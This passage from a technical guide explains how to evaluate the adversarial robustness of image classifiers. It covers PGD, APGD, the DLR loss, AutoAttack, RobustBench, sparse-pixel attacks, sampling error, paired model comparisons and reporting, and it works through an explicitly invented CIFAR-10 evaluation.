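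They also tested six newer defences, five of them from RobustBench, and found that an unconstrained attack failed on at least two out of ten images for each. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong, because an attack can get stuck far outside the budget and still search well inside it. The failures are a good reason to try another loss, but they don't show how much too high the reported accuracy is.

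### Planting adversarial examples

Within a normal budget, the evaluator doesn't know how many adversarial examples exist, so a failed search is hard to interpret. To check that a new attack works, Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it on models known to be vulnerable, either defences that others have already broken or models built to be insecure.

In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues tested attacks by planting known adversarial examples. An evaluator can do something similar by keeping the defence and its hidden layers, picking an allowed perturbation of each image, and training a new final layer that gives the perturbed image a different label from the original. Once the evaluator has confirmed both labels, an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget. If the attack finds one for only 60% of images, its failures on the original model are poor evidence of robustness. Finding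 one for every image is reassuring but not conclusive, because planted examples may be easier to reach than those of the original model.

### A robustness claim from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence called oscillatory predictive learning in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. The network's units behave like coupled oscillators and pull one another towards agreement. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify, and it never trains on adversarial examples. Its oscillators start from random states, so the model is randomised.

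They tested it on CIFAR-10 using PGD with five restarts and five random draws per gradient, which takes up to 2,500 gradient computations per image at 100 steps. They also ran the version of AutoAttack for randomised models with 20 draws, Square Attack, and adversarial examples transferred from a ResNet-50. A further test used ordinary Gaussian noise. The ℓ∞ results at 8/255 were:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
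|---|---|
| None | 86.81 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10 |
| AutoAttack for randomised models (mean of five networks) | 76.63 |
| Square Attack | 81.81 |
| Transferred from ResNet-50, 100 steps | 70.59 |

Habibi and colleagues see the steady fall from 79.80% to 76.10% as consistent with informative gradients. The fall does suggest that the gradients are of some use, since PGD breaks more images with more steps, but partly misleading gradients can also produce slow progress. The small drop between 50 and 100 steps shows that this attack has nearly finished, but a different attack could still break many more images. If the code tests the label at every step, chance errors could also account for some of the fall.

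Under the ℓ∞ budget, the transferred attack broke about 50% more images than 100 steps of PGD did, even though it uses no information about the defended network. It was also stronger under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 82.11% under PGD and 78.52% under the transferred attack. Chance errors are unlikely to explain this, because PGD's five restarts give a randomised model more chances to misclassify an image. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the ℓ∞ result and say that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further. They also argue that Square Attack's weakness relative to PGD counts against gradient masking, since a classic sign of masking is Square Attack beating PGD. By the same reasoning, the transferred attack's strength suggests masking, and Square Attack's weakness could be due to the model's randomness.

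The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%. The paper's main comparison uses 76.63%, which is 5.34 points above the 71.29% of the best earlier randomised defence. Counting the transferred attack puts the network below the earlier defence's score, but ranking the two would require running the same attack on the earlier one.

The first check would be to combine the PGD and transfer results image by image. Accuracy would stay at 70.59% if both attacks broke the same images and fall to about 60% if they broke entirely different ones. Starting PGD from the transferred examples might lower it further.

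Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four gives a close relative of the defended network, with 92.06% clean accuracy and 0.03% robust accuracy. The low robust accuracy shows that the attack code works on this architecture. Adversarial examples from the four-dimensional network may also transfer to the defended network better than those from a ResNet-50, because the two networks are closely related.

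The sceptic would also fix the oscillators' starting states and attack the resulting deterministic network, then restore the randomness and increase the number of draws until accuracy stopped falling. Finally, the ℓ∞ attacks all used a budget of 8/255, and repeating PGD at 16/255, 32/255 and beyond would take little extra work. If accuracy levelled off well above zero as the budget grew, the attack would be at fault.

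## Stronger tests after PGD

Switching to a different attack often lowers a network's measured accuracy more than running PGD for longer does. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides a clear example. Its method, FGSM-SDI, trains on single FGSM steps from learned starting points instead of random ones. A small three-layer network takes each image and the signs of its gradient as input, and is trained to produce a starting point from which the FGSM step will fool the classifier.

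The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for FGSM-SDI and three other training methods, all on the same architecture. FGSM-CKPT sets the size of the training perturbation separately for each image. The C&W attack uses the margin loss, and APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Accuracy (%) | FGSM-SDI | PGD training | FGSM, random start | FGSM-CKPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
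| Clean | 84.86 | 82.32 | 73.81 | 90.29 |
| PGD-10 | 53.73 | 53.76 | 42.31 | 41.96 |
| PGD-20 | 52.54 | 52.83 | 41.55 | 39.84 |
| PGD-50 | 52.18 | 52.60 | 41.26 | 39.15 |
| C&W | 51.00 | 51.08 | 39.84 | 41.13 |
| APGD | 51.84 | 52.29 | 41.02 | 38.45 |
| AutoAttack | 48.50 | 48.68 | 37.07 | 37.15 |

Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 50 lowered FGSM-SDI's accuracy by 1.55 points, and most of that drop came from the first ten extra steps. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 3.68 points, though an evaluator who saw only the PGD results would reasonably conclude that accuracy had leveled off at about 52%.

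Random-start FGSM led FGSM-CKPT by about two points under PGD-50, but the two were level under AutoAttack. The main claim of Jia and colleagues still holds under AutoAttack, since FGSM-SDI stays within 0.2 points of PGD training and trains in 83 minutes instead of 265.

The gap can be much larger on a network that has collapsed. When the small network received only the image and not the gradient, the classifier ended training with 21.34% accuracy under PGD-10, 7.59% under PGD-50 and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

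### APGD and its step-size rule

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because evaluators kept overestimating robustness, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. They blamed PGD's fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss and the habit of relying on PGD alone. With most fixed step sizes, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so a large step count is weak evidence that the attack is strong. Someone, usually the defence's developer, also has to choose the step size for each new defence.

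Auto-PGD, or APGD, needs only the number of steps. It starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and halves it when progress stalls. Each update also keeps some of the previous movement, which is known as momentum. With η for the current step size and g for the gradient at xₖ, the update under an ℓ∞ limit is

z = Π(xₖ + η · sign(g))

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

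In a 100-step run, APGD considers halving the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. The early steps explore the allowed set widely, and the later ones search near the best point found.

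The two-pixel image with a clean margin of 3.205 shows why this helps. With fixed steps of 0.01, the attack never fooled that classifier, however long it ran. In a 100-step APGD run from the clean image, without momentum to keep the arithmetic simple, the first pixel reaches its limit at once and stays there.

| Steps | Step size | u₂ alternates between | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 0.06 | −3 and 3 | 1.405 |
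| 23–41 | 0.03 | 0 and 3 | 0.205 |
| 42–57 | 0.015 | 0 and 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 58 | 0.0075 | lands on 0.75 | −0.001 |

In each of the first three stages, only about half of the steps raise the loss, so APGD halves the step size after each one. The first step after the third halving lands in the narrow band of adversarial examples. A fixed step size of 0.0075 (ε/4) would have succeeded at step 5, but the evaluator would have had to choose that value.

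### The DLR loss

AutoAttack's other change to PGD is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, loss. Let z_y be the true class's score, and let z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on be all the scores from highest to lowest. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the margin. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 1,000, so the ratio stays the same. For example, if the true class scores 9 and the next two classes score 7 and 4, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. With scores of 9,000, 7,000 and 4,000, it is still −2,000/5,000 = −0.4, whereas the plain margin loss goes from −2 to −2,000. Adding the same number to every score also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between scores.

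The loss is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Because the loss contains no softmax, high confidence can't shrink its gradient to zero in the way described earlier for cross-entropy.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards a chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because t may be the class with the third-highest score. With the original denominator, the ratio would then be 1 for any correctly classified image, so its gradient would be zero.

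Croce and Hein's comparison of losses on 43 models, described earlier, also covered DLR and APGD. The fixed-step attack in the table is PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. They tried six fixed-step versions, and this one did best most often.

| Average robust accuracy (%) | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps of ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

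Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step rule. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR lowered average accuracy by about four to five points, while replacing fixed steps with APGD lowered it by one or two. The margin loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, but on one model it left accuracy 21 points higher, and it never beat DLR by more than five points.

### FAB, Square Attack and the combination

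AutoAttack runs APGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with targeted DLR, and adds two attacks that work differently. One of them, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as flat, moves towards it, and then tries to get closer to the original image. If the smallest perturbation it finds is within ε, the image counts as broken.

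Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that improve its objective, which it calculates from the model's scores. Masked gradients therefore don't affect it, but it usually needs many more evaluations of the model than PGD does.

| Part of AutoAttack | Runs per image | Length of each run |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 steps |
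| APGD, targeted DLR | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | 9, one per target class | 100 steps |
| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. On one CIFAR-10 network, five untargeted restarts of APGD with DLR reduced accuracy to 48.41%, while the nine targeted runs reduced it to 35.93%.

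An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts. For such an image, the two APGD parts alone take 1,000 gradient computations, twice as many as PGD-50-10.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, using the same settings throughout. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for 48 of the 49 deterministic models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for eight. The exception, a network by Qin and colleagues, scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with the reported 52.81%. The reported figure used PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes up to 36,000 gradient computations per image.

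The table compares that network with five other CIFAR-10 defences, one each from the groups of Mądry, Wong, Pang, Chan and Xiao. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for every network except Xiao's, which had a nearly identical budget of 0.031.

| Accuracy (%) | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin | 55.70 | 52.85 | 53.28 | 60.01 | 52.84 | 52.81 |
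| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Wong | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 | 46.06 |
| Pang | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Chan | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| Xiao | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

Targeted DLR did almost as well as the whole ensemble on the networks of Qin, Mądry and Wong. Wong and colleagues had reported an average robust accuracy of 46.06% under PGD-50-10, which was nearly three percentage points too high even with 500 gradient computations per image.

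The other three networks show why AutoAttack includes several kinds of attack. On Pang's network, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% accuracy, but FAB and APGD with DLR broke every image. On Xiao's network, FAB broke nothing, and Square Attack broke more images than either version of APGD. Combining the attacks image by image lowered accuracy by another two points because the gradient-based attacks had broken some images that Square Attack missed.

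Targeted DLR was the most reliable single attack. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89. But on MNIST, Square Attack left lower accuracy than the other three on eight of the nine networks, and tied with targeted DLR at 0% on the ninth.

### How close ordinary PGD can come

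Doldo and colleagues argue that ordinary PGD is better than these comparisons suggest. On five robust ImageNet models, they ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4, using cross-entropy as the loss. For all but one model, the accuracy was within one percentage point of the leaderboard's figure, which comes from an ensemble of attacks. The difference was up to three points on CIFAR-10 and up to seven on CIFAR-100.

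This is good evidence that a long PGD run can give a fairly tight bound on the robust accuracy of many adversarially trained networks, particularly on ImageNet. It doesn't show the same for PGD-10 or PGD-50, because the run was 20 to 100 times as long. The evaluator also can't tell which models will be exceptions without running the stronger attack.

They also claim that PGD is often stronger than APGD. On seven CIFAR networks, they compared up to 500 steps of PGD with five 100-step runs of APGD, using cross-entropy loss for both. PGD lowered accuracy more than APGD did on five of the seven networks, and on four of those the difference was about 7 to 11 points.

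Those large gaps are suspicious. On one of the four, a network by Carmon and colleagues, APGD left 69.35% accuracy. Croce and Hein had earlier got 61.74% on the same published network with a single 100-step run on cross-entropy. Five runs should lower accuracy at least as much as one, so something in the newer setup probably weakened APGD. PGD's 62.02% is close to the older APGD result, and the full AutoAttack gives 59.53%.

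The practical advice is better supported than the claim about APGD. PGD takes little computation if it stops at the first success or when it detects a cycle, and the images it succeeds on don't need to go through the slower attacks. An evaluator can therefore run PGD first, then run AutoAttack only on the images where PGD fails.

### RobustBench and what it leaves out

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack as its standard test for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness. Croce and colleagues run it on submitted models themselves, so the figures don't depend on the developers' evaluations. Developers have to describe the defence in a public paper and share the trained weights. The leaderboard can list a model temporarily without its weights, but marks the result as unverified. If another attack leaves lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the leaderboard lists the lower figure in a separate column. It also marks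 which models had extra training data, which raises both clean and robust accuracy.

The rules exclude three kinds of classifier:

| Excluded classifier | Why AutoAttack is unreliable on it |
|---|---|
| Its gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, for example because it rounds the pixels | Three of the four attacks need gradients |
| It makes random choices while classifying | Gradients and answers vary from one run to the next |
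| It solves an optimisation problem for each image | Backpropagation through the solver is very difficult or takes too much computation |

These exclusions make the ranking more trustworthy but narrower. A defence may be absent because nobody has a standard way to test it, so its absence is not evidence of how robust it is.

In 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations. The best entries under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets were still variants of PGD training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and weight averaging.

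AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets all the rules. Xiao's network, which uses the k-Winners-Take-All activations described earlier, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, accuracy fell to 7.40%. They then added the automatic warning for cases where Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks, with a threshold of 0.2 percentage points.

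The collection of models also helps researchers judge new attacks, which they often test only on the networks of Mądry and colleagues and of the TRADES developers. The top two attacks on the 2021 leaderboard for Mądry and colleagues' networks differed by only 0.03 points, so a new attack could take first place there without being much better in general.

### The same attack in different libraries

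Even the name of a strong attack doesn't fully specify the test, because the same attack can have several implementations. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2025) tested 102 versions of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attack developers' own code. The tests used each version's default settings and covered five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models.

Comparing attacks by their number of steps can be unfair, because one step may require several passes through the model. AttackBench therefore counts every forward and every backward pass as a query and stops each attack at 2,000 queries per image. PGD uses two queries per step, so it can run for 1,000 steps. Restarts and internal searches count toward the same limit.

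For each image, AttackBench records the smallest perturbation with which the attack succeeds. This gives a curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, and a stronger attack has a smaller area under its curve. If A is that area, A* is the area for the best result from any attack on each image, c is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the size at which the combined attacks break everything, the score is

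optimality = (c · ε₀ − A) ÷ (c · ε₀ − A*)

Suppose clean accuracy is 0.95 and the combined attacks break every image with changes of at most 10 brightness levels. An attack that never succeeds has an area of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If the best possible area is 4.5 and the attack under test has an area of 5, its optimality is 4.5/5, or 90%.

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all colour values, APGD scored 90.9% in the original code but only 26% in the ART library. ART runs five random starts by default, while the original code runs one, and the extra starts used up the queries before the attack could try smaller perturbations. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 39.1% in the original code and 97% in the AdvLib library. The original code uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the DLR loss.

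Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including two that made attacks crash. But the large gaps for APGD came at least partly from default settings, which an evaluator can change. The scores also depend on the search for small perturbations, so a score of 26% doesn't mean ART's APGD would do equally badly in a test at a fixed budget of 8/255. A paper still needs to name the library, its version and any settings that differ from the library's defaults.

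Ordinary PGD did well in this comparison. Its best version scored 93.2% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, compared with 97.6% for APGD with several target classes. None of the attacks reached 100%, so each missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

### Where AutoAttack falls short

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack. The standard version is less reliable against randomised defences, so AutoAttack has a separate version for them, which averages each gradient over 20 random draws. It leaves out FAB because FAB stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change in the model can undo its success. In this version, Square Attack accepts a change only if it helps on average over 20 evaluations.

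This version still lowered the reported accuracy in all nine randomised tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them, but most of the drop came from APGD. On one randomised ensemble with 82.39% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 48.81%, while Square Attack reduced it only to 78.61%, and the combined figure was 45.56%. If the averaged gradients had been misleading, Square Attack would have done very little to expose a false claim of robustness.

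Many defences that purify the image before classifying it run an optimisation for each image, which is why RobustBench excludes them. An attack can get around the optimisation by using a substitute gradient, as one did for PixelDefend, but someone has to choose a substitute that suits the purifier, and AutoAttack's settings are fixed.

The alternative is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the particular defence. It can be as simple as the 30 restarts of Square Attack on Xiao's network, or it may need a new loss, a substitute for part of the model, or a different starting point, as with the ensemble defence described earlier.

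Developers can't establish that a defence is robust just by running their own adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues point out that several of the defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* already had adaptive evaluations, and many of them still failed against new attacks. A developer who designs both the defence and the attack may overlook the same weakness both times. Developers can also tune a defence until it passes a fixed public test, which is partly why RobustBench invites outside attacks.

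AutoAttack and adaptive attacks complement each other. AutoAttack makes results comparable across papers and catches common mistakes without tuning. An adaptive attack is designed to find mistakes specific to one defence, but its result depends on the attacker's skill and effort.

### A different norm is a different test

All these attacks can make a robustness figure more accurate for one threat model, but they provide little information about robustness under another. A pixel-sparse attacker can change only a few pixels but can set each of them to any value. Turning one black pixel white changes each of its colour values by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8.

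*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests five RobustBench networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness on CIFAR-10. An attack that changed 20 of each image's 1,024 pixels reduced their accuracy to between 3.1% and 8.5%.

The attack, called GRS, starts from a random set of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It uses the gradient to pick candidate pixels to add or drop, and sets each new pixel to the top or bottom of its range according to the gradient's sign. GRS then runs the classifier and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen.

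That check is necessary because the gradient describes only small changes. On nine RobustBench models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. When GRS skipped the check and accepted every swap, as PGD accepts every step, the CIFAR-10 networks tested kept 11.5 to 29.2 points more accuracy than they did with the check.

On ImageNet, ℓ∞ training sometimes gave no advantage at all against this attacker. With 20 pixels changed out of about 50,000, GRS left these accuracies:

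| ImageNet network | Training | Accuracy with 20 pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 17.2 |
| ResNet-50, Wong | ℓ∞ | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50, Salman | ℓ∞ | 20.3 |
| ResNet-18, Salman | ℓ∞ | 10.5 |
| XCiT-S12 | ℓ∞ | 44.6 |

The XCiT result shows that robustness under one norm can come with robustness under another. But the two ResNet-50 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness had accuracy within about three points of the ordinary network's. Networks trained on sparse attacks can do much better than the ℓ∞ networks did on CIFAR-10. Two of them kept 34.8% and 58.0% accuracy when 20 pixels were changed.

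The usual test for this threat model is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two gradient-based attacks and one random search. GRS was significantly stronger on 8 of the 18 main settings, with less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, but the ensemble also broke 263 that GRS missed.

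## A complete evaluation, from plan to report

The CIFAR-10 classifier in this example and all its results are invented. Its developer claims that it withstands changes of up to eight levels per colour value. The classifier is a network trained on PGD examples, with one unusual part, a median filter that replaces each colour value with the median of the 3 × 3 block around it before the image enters the network.

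An evaluator with the code and weights can test the claim in stages, running each later stage only on the images that the classifier still gets right. Each accuracy below is a share of all 10,000 test images.

| Stage | Images entering | Gradient computations, at most | Images still correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 10,000 | 0 | 8,500 | 85.0 |
| PGD-10 | 8,500 | 85,000 | 5,300 | 53.0 |
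| PGD-50-10 | 5,300 | 2,650,000 | 5,050 | 50.5 |
| Failure checks | 5,050 | 1,055,000 | 5,010 | 50.1 |
| AutoAttack | 5,010 | 9,519,000 | 4,800 | 48.0 |
| Adaptive attack | 4,800 | 2,400,000 | 4,610 | 46.1 |

### Before the first attack

The evaluator writes down the threat model before running anything, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. In this example, the attacker knows the whole classifier, including its median filter, and may change every colour value by up to 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale before the filter runs. The attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class.

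The threat model sets no limit on the number of attack steps, so "robust to 50-step attacks" describes a test rather than a threat model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that such limits are not meaningful, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Measuring clean accuracy also checks the set-up. If the developer reports 85% and the evaluator gets 60%, something is probably wrong with the preprocessing or the weights, and the evaluator should fix it before attacking.

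The network must also be in evaluation mode, which the SecML-Torch tutorial sets right after loading its model. In training mode, a common layer called batch normalisation rescales each image's activations using statistics from the whole batch, so the output for one image depends on the others. The batches change as the evaluator removes broken images between stages, so an image could get a different label without its pixels changing.

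### Running the stages

PGD-10, with cross-entropy, a random start and a step size of 2/255, breaks 3,200 images, and PGD-50-10 breaks another 250. If PGD-10 is the first ten steps of the first long run, the robust accuracy is the same as if PGD-50-10 had been run on the full test set. With different random starts it may be slightly lower, but every broken image still has a confirmed adversarial example.

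The evaluator then runs three of the failure checks described earlier:

- At a budget of 128/255, 100 steps of PGD break all 500 correctly classified images in a random sample, as they should.
- Doubling the steps to 100, again with ten restarts, breaks one of 500 randomly chosen survivors. At that rate it would break about ten of the 5,050, or a tenth of a point.
- Adversarial examples made on the network without its filter break 39 images that PGD-50-10 missed.

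The 39 images count as failures because the changes are within the budget and the full classifier gets them wrong. They also suggest that PGD may not work well against the filter. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether such images have something in common.

AutoAttack breaks another 210 images, but it also relies heavily on the filter's gradient. In each 3 × 3 block, only the median value affects the filter's output. A value that isn't the median of any block has a gradient of zero, so an attack that follows the sign of the gradient doesn't change it at that step.

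For the adaptive attack, the evaluator uses BPDA and replaces the filter with a plain average in the backward pass, so all nine values receive a gradient. Five runs of 100 steps on the margin loss break another 190 images. The classifier's robust accuracy is therefore at most 46.1%, more than four points below the PGD-50-10 result.

### What the evaluation costs

Running both PGD attacks on all 10,000 images could take 5.1 million gradient computations. The staged version takes at most 85,000 + 2,650,000 = 2,735,000, a little over half as many. It skips the 1,500 images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and runs only the short attack on another 3,200.

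Stopping at the first success saves further computation without changing the result, because one confirmed error proves that an image isn't robust. A randomised model needs the extra care described earlier. The saving is larger for weaker models. If PGD broke all 8,500 images at step three, the attack would take 25,500 gradient computations. Here, 5,050 images survive PGD-50-10 and use all 500 computations each, so early stopping can save less than 5% of that stage's maximum.

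Abandoning images that seem hard to attack is a riskier way to save computation. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) uses this strategy and reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defences, with about a tenth of the iterations, so the risk can be worth taking. But an abandoned image counts as correct even if a longer search would have found a successful attack, which can raise the reported accuracy.

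In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang and colleagues recorded 2.15 GPU-hours for their 10-step attack and 41.03 for their 200-step attack. Twenty times as many steps took 19 times as long, as one would expect if every run continues to the end. They couldn't stop at the first error because they needed the largest fall in the margin for each image.

Their introduction gives these times as totals for all 42 encoders, but an appendix gives them as the range of times per encoder. The totals are more plausible because they work out to roughly 500 gradient computations a second for both attacks, whereas 41 hours for one encoder would mean only about a dozen a second on a recent data-centre GPU.

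AutoAttack takes the most computation in the illustrative evaluation. Its three gradient-based parts take up to 1,900 steps per surviving image, and Square Attack evaluates the classifier up to about 25 million times in total. PGD-50-10 removes 250 images from AutoAttack's list, which saves at most 475,000 gradient steps, but it can take 2.65 million itself. The reason to run it is to compare the classifier with published PGD-50-10 results, so an evaluator who doesn't need that comparison can go from PGD-10 to the checks and AutoAttack.

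*Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis et al., 2025) timed AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using a single GPU. AutoAttack also works in stages, running each attack only on the images that earlier attacks failed to break. The table gives running totals for two of the paper's four models: an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and a network that relies on misleading gradients.

| Attacks run so far | ResNet-18, images broken (%) | Time (seconds) | Misleading gradients, images broken (%) | Time (seconds) |
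|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 38.8 | 20 | 64.3 | 22 |
| + targeted APGD | 41.4 | 139 | 75.6 | 193 |
| + FAB | 41.4 | 308 | 75.6 | 359 |
| + Square Attack | 41.4 | 548 | 86.5 | 672 |

On the ResNet-18, the last two attacks took three quarters of the time and broke no further images. Melis and colleagues conclude that they aren't worth running on robust models whose gradients aren't misleading. Skipping them is reasonable when testing many versions of a familiar network, but with a new defence the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the gradients are misleading. On the other network, Square Attack broke another 11% of the images.

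At the same speed, all 10,000 images would take about an hour and a half on the ResNet-18. On the largest of the four models, a transformer, they would take nearly 17 hours.

### Sampling error

A smaller sample takes less time but gives a less precise result. For a measured accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Near 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points with 1,000 images and ±1 point with 10,000. Halving the interval requires four times as many images. Croce and Hein used the full test set for every deterministic model except those on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

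For the pretrained network of Hendrycks and colleagues, the 52.9% measured on 1,000 images has a confidence interval of about 49.8% to 56.0%. The 57.2% measured without restarts is above that range, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop, but the drop could be anywhere from just over one percentage point to about seven.

The interval accounts only for the choice of images, not for adversarial examples that the attack missed or differences between networks trained with different random seeds.

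### Comparing two models image by image

Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence with its components removed, to see what each one adds. Suppose the evaluator runs the attacks on 1,000 images with and without the median filter, and accuracy is 46% with it and 44% without it. Treating these as results from separate samples gives a difference of 2 ± 4.4 points, which is too uncertain to show whether the filter helps.

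But both versions were tested on the same images, and an image that both get right or both get wrong says nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of images that only the version with the filter gets right, and c the number that only the version without it gets right. The difference and its approximate 95% interval are then

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

| Only right with filter (b) | Only right without filter (c) | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
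|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 2.0 | 0.3 to 3.7 |
| 220 | 200 | 2.0 | −2.0 to 6.0 |

The overall accuracies are the same in both rows. In the top row the versions disagree on only 80 images, so a lead of 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. In the bottom row they disagree on 420, and the same lead could easily be due to chance. Even in the top row, the lead may come from a weaker attack on the filtered version rather than from greater robustness.

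Huang and colleagues tested every encoder on the same 994 images, so the results can be compared image by image. They also compared two methods of making ViT-B/16 more robust, measuring how much survival still fell between the 10-step and 200-step attacks. The fall was 3.73 points smaller with one method (95% interval 1.58 to 5.91). They calculated the interval with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the images, keeping each image's results for the two methods together, and recalculates the difference.

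The evaluator therefore has to save the result for each image, not just the overall accuracy. Cinà and colleagues identify every image by a hash of its contents, so they can match results even if two programs process the images in different orders.

The comparison must use the same threat model and equally thorough attacks for both models. Carlini and colleagues warn against concluding that one defence is better under attack X and another under attack Y, especially if one attack is weak. If a later evaluation lowered a competing defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, the comparison should use 80%.

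### Writing the report

A short report line for the illustrative classifier could read:

The model correctly classified 85.0% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack, 50.5% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and 46.1% ± 1.0 under all attacks combined. The attacks used random starts, an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The model was in evaluation mode, and the worst result counted for each image.

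The fuller description belongs in a table:

| Item | Entry for the illustrative classifier |
|---|---|
| Norm and budget | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, before normalisation |
| Place of the perturbation | The input image, before the median filter |
| PGD steps and step size | 50 steps, α = 2/255 |
| Restarts and starting points | 10 runs, each from a uniform random point within the budget |
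| Loss | Cross-entropy for PGD, margin loss for the adaptive attack |
| Selection rule | Label tested after every step; an image counts as correct only if it survives every run of every attack |
| Images | All 10,000 test images; errors on clean images count as failures |
| Model mode | Evaluation mode; no random parts, so no noise to fix |
| Other attacks | Transfer from the network without the filter; standard AutoAttack; five 100-step runs with a substitute gradient for the filter |
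| Choice of settings | Step count checked by doubling it on 500 survivors |
| Code version | Exact versions of the attack code, AutoAttack and PyTorch, plus a checksum of the weights file |

For a randomised model, the mode entry should state whether the noise was fixed and how many draws each gradient used. Croce and Hein evaluated most randomised models five times and reported the mean and standard deviation, which were 45.56% and 0.20 points for one ensemble.

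The staged 48.0% is not quite a standard AutoAttack result, because PGD and the transferred attack had already removed some images before AutoAttack ran. To compare the classifier with others on the RobustBench leaderboard, the evaluator should run AutoAttack separately on all the correctly classified images and report that robust accuracy too.

Publishing the code and weights lets others check the result. The team that re-examined the 2018 ICLR defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues, who recommend providing a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an image. They also recommend a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks instead of a long table of near-identical ones.

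### Judging two short claims

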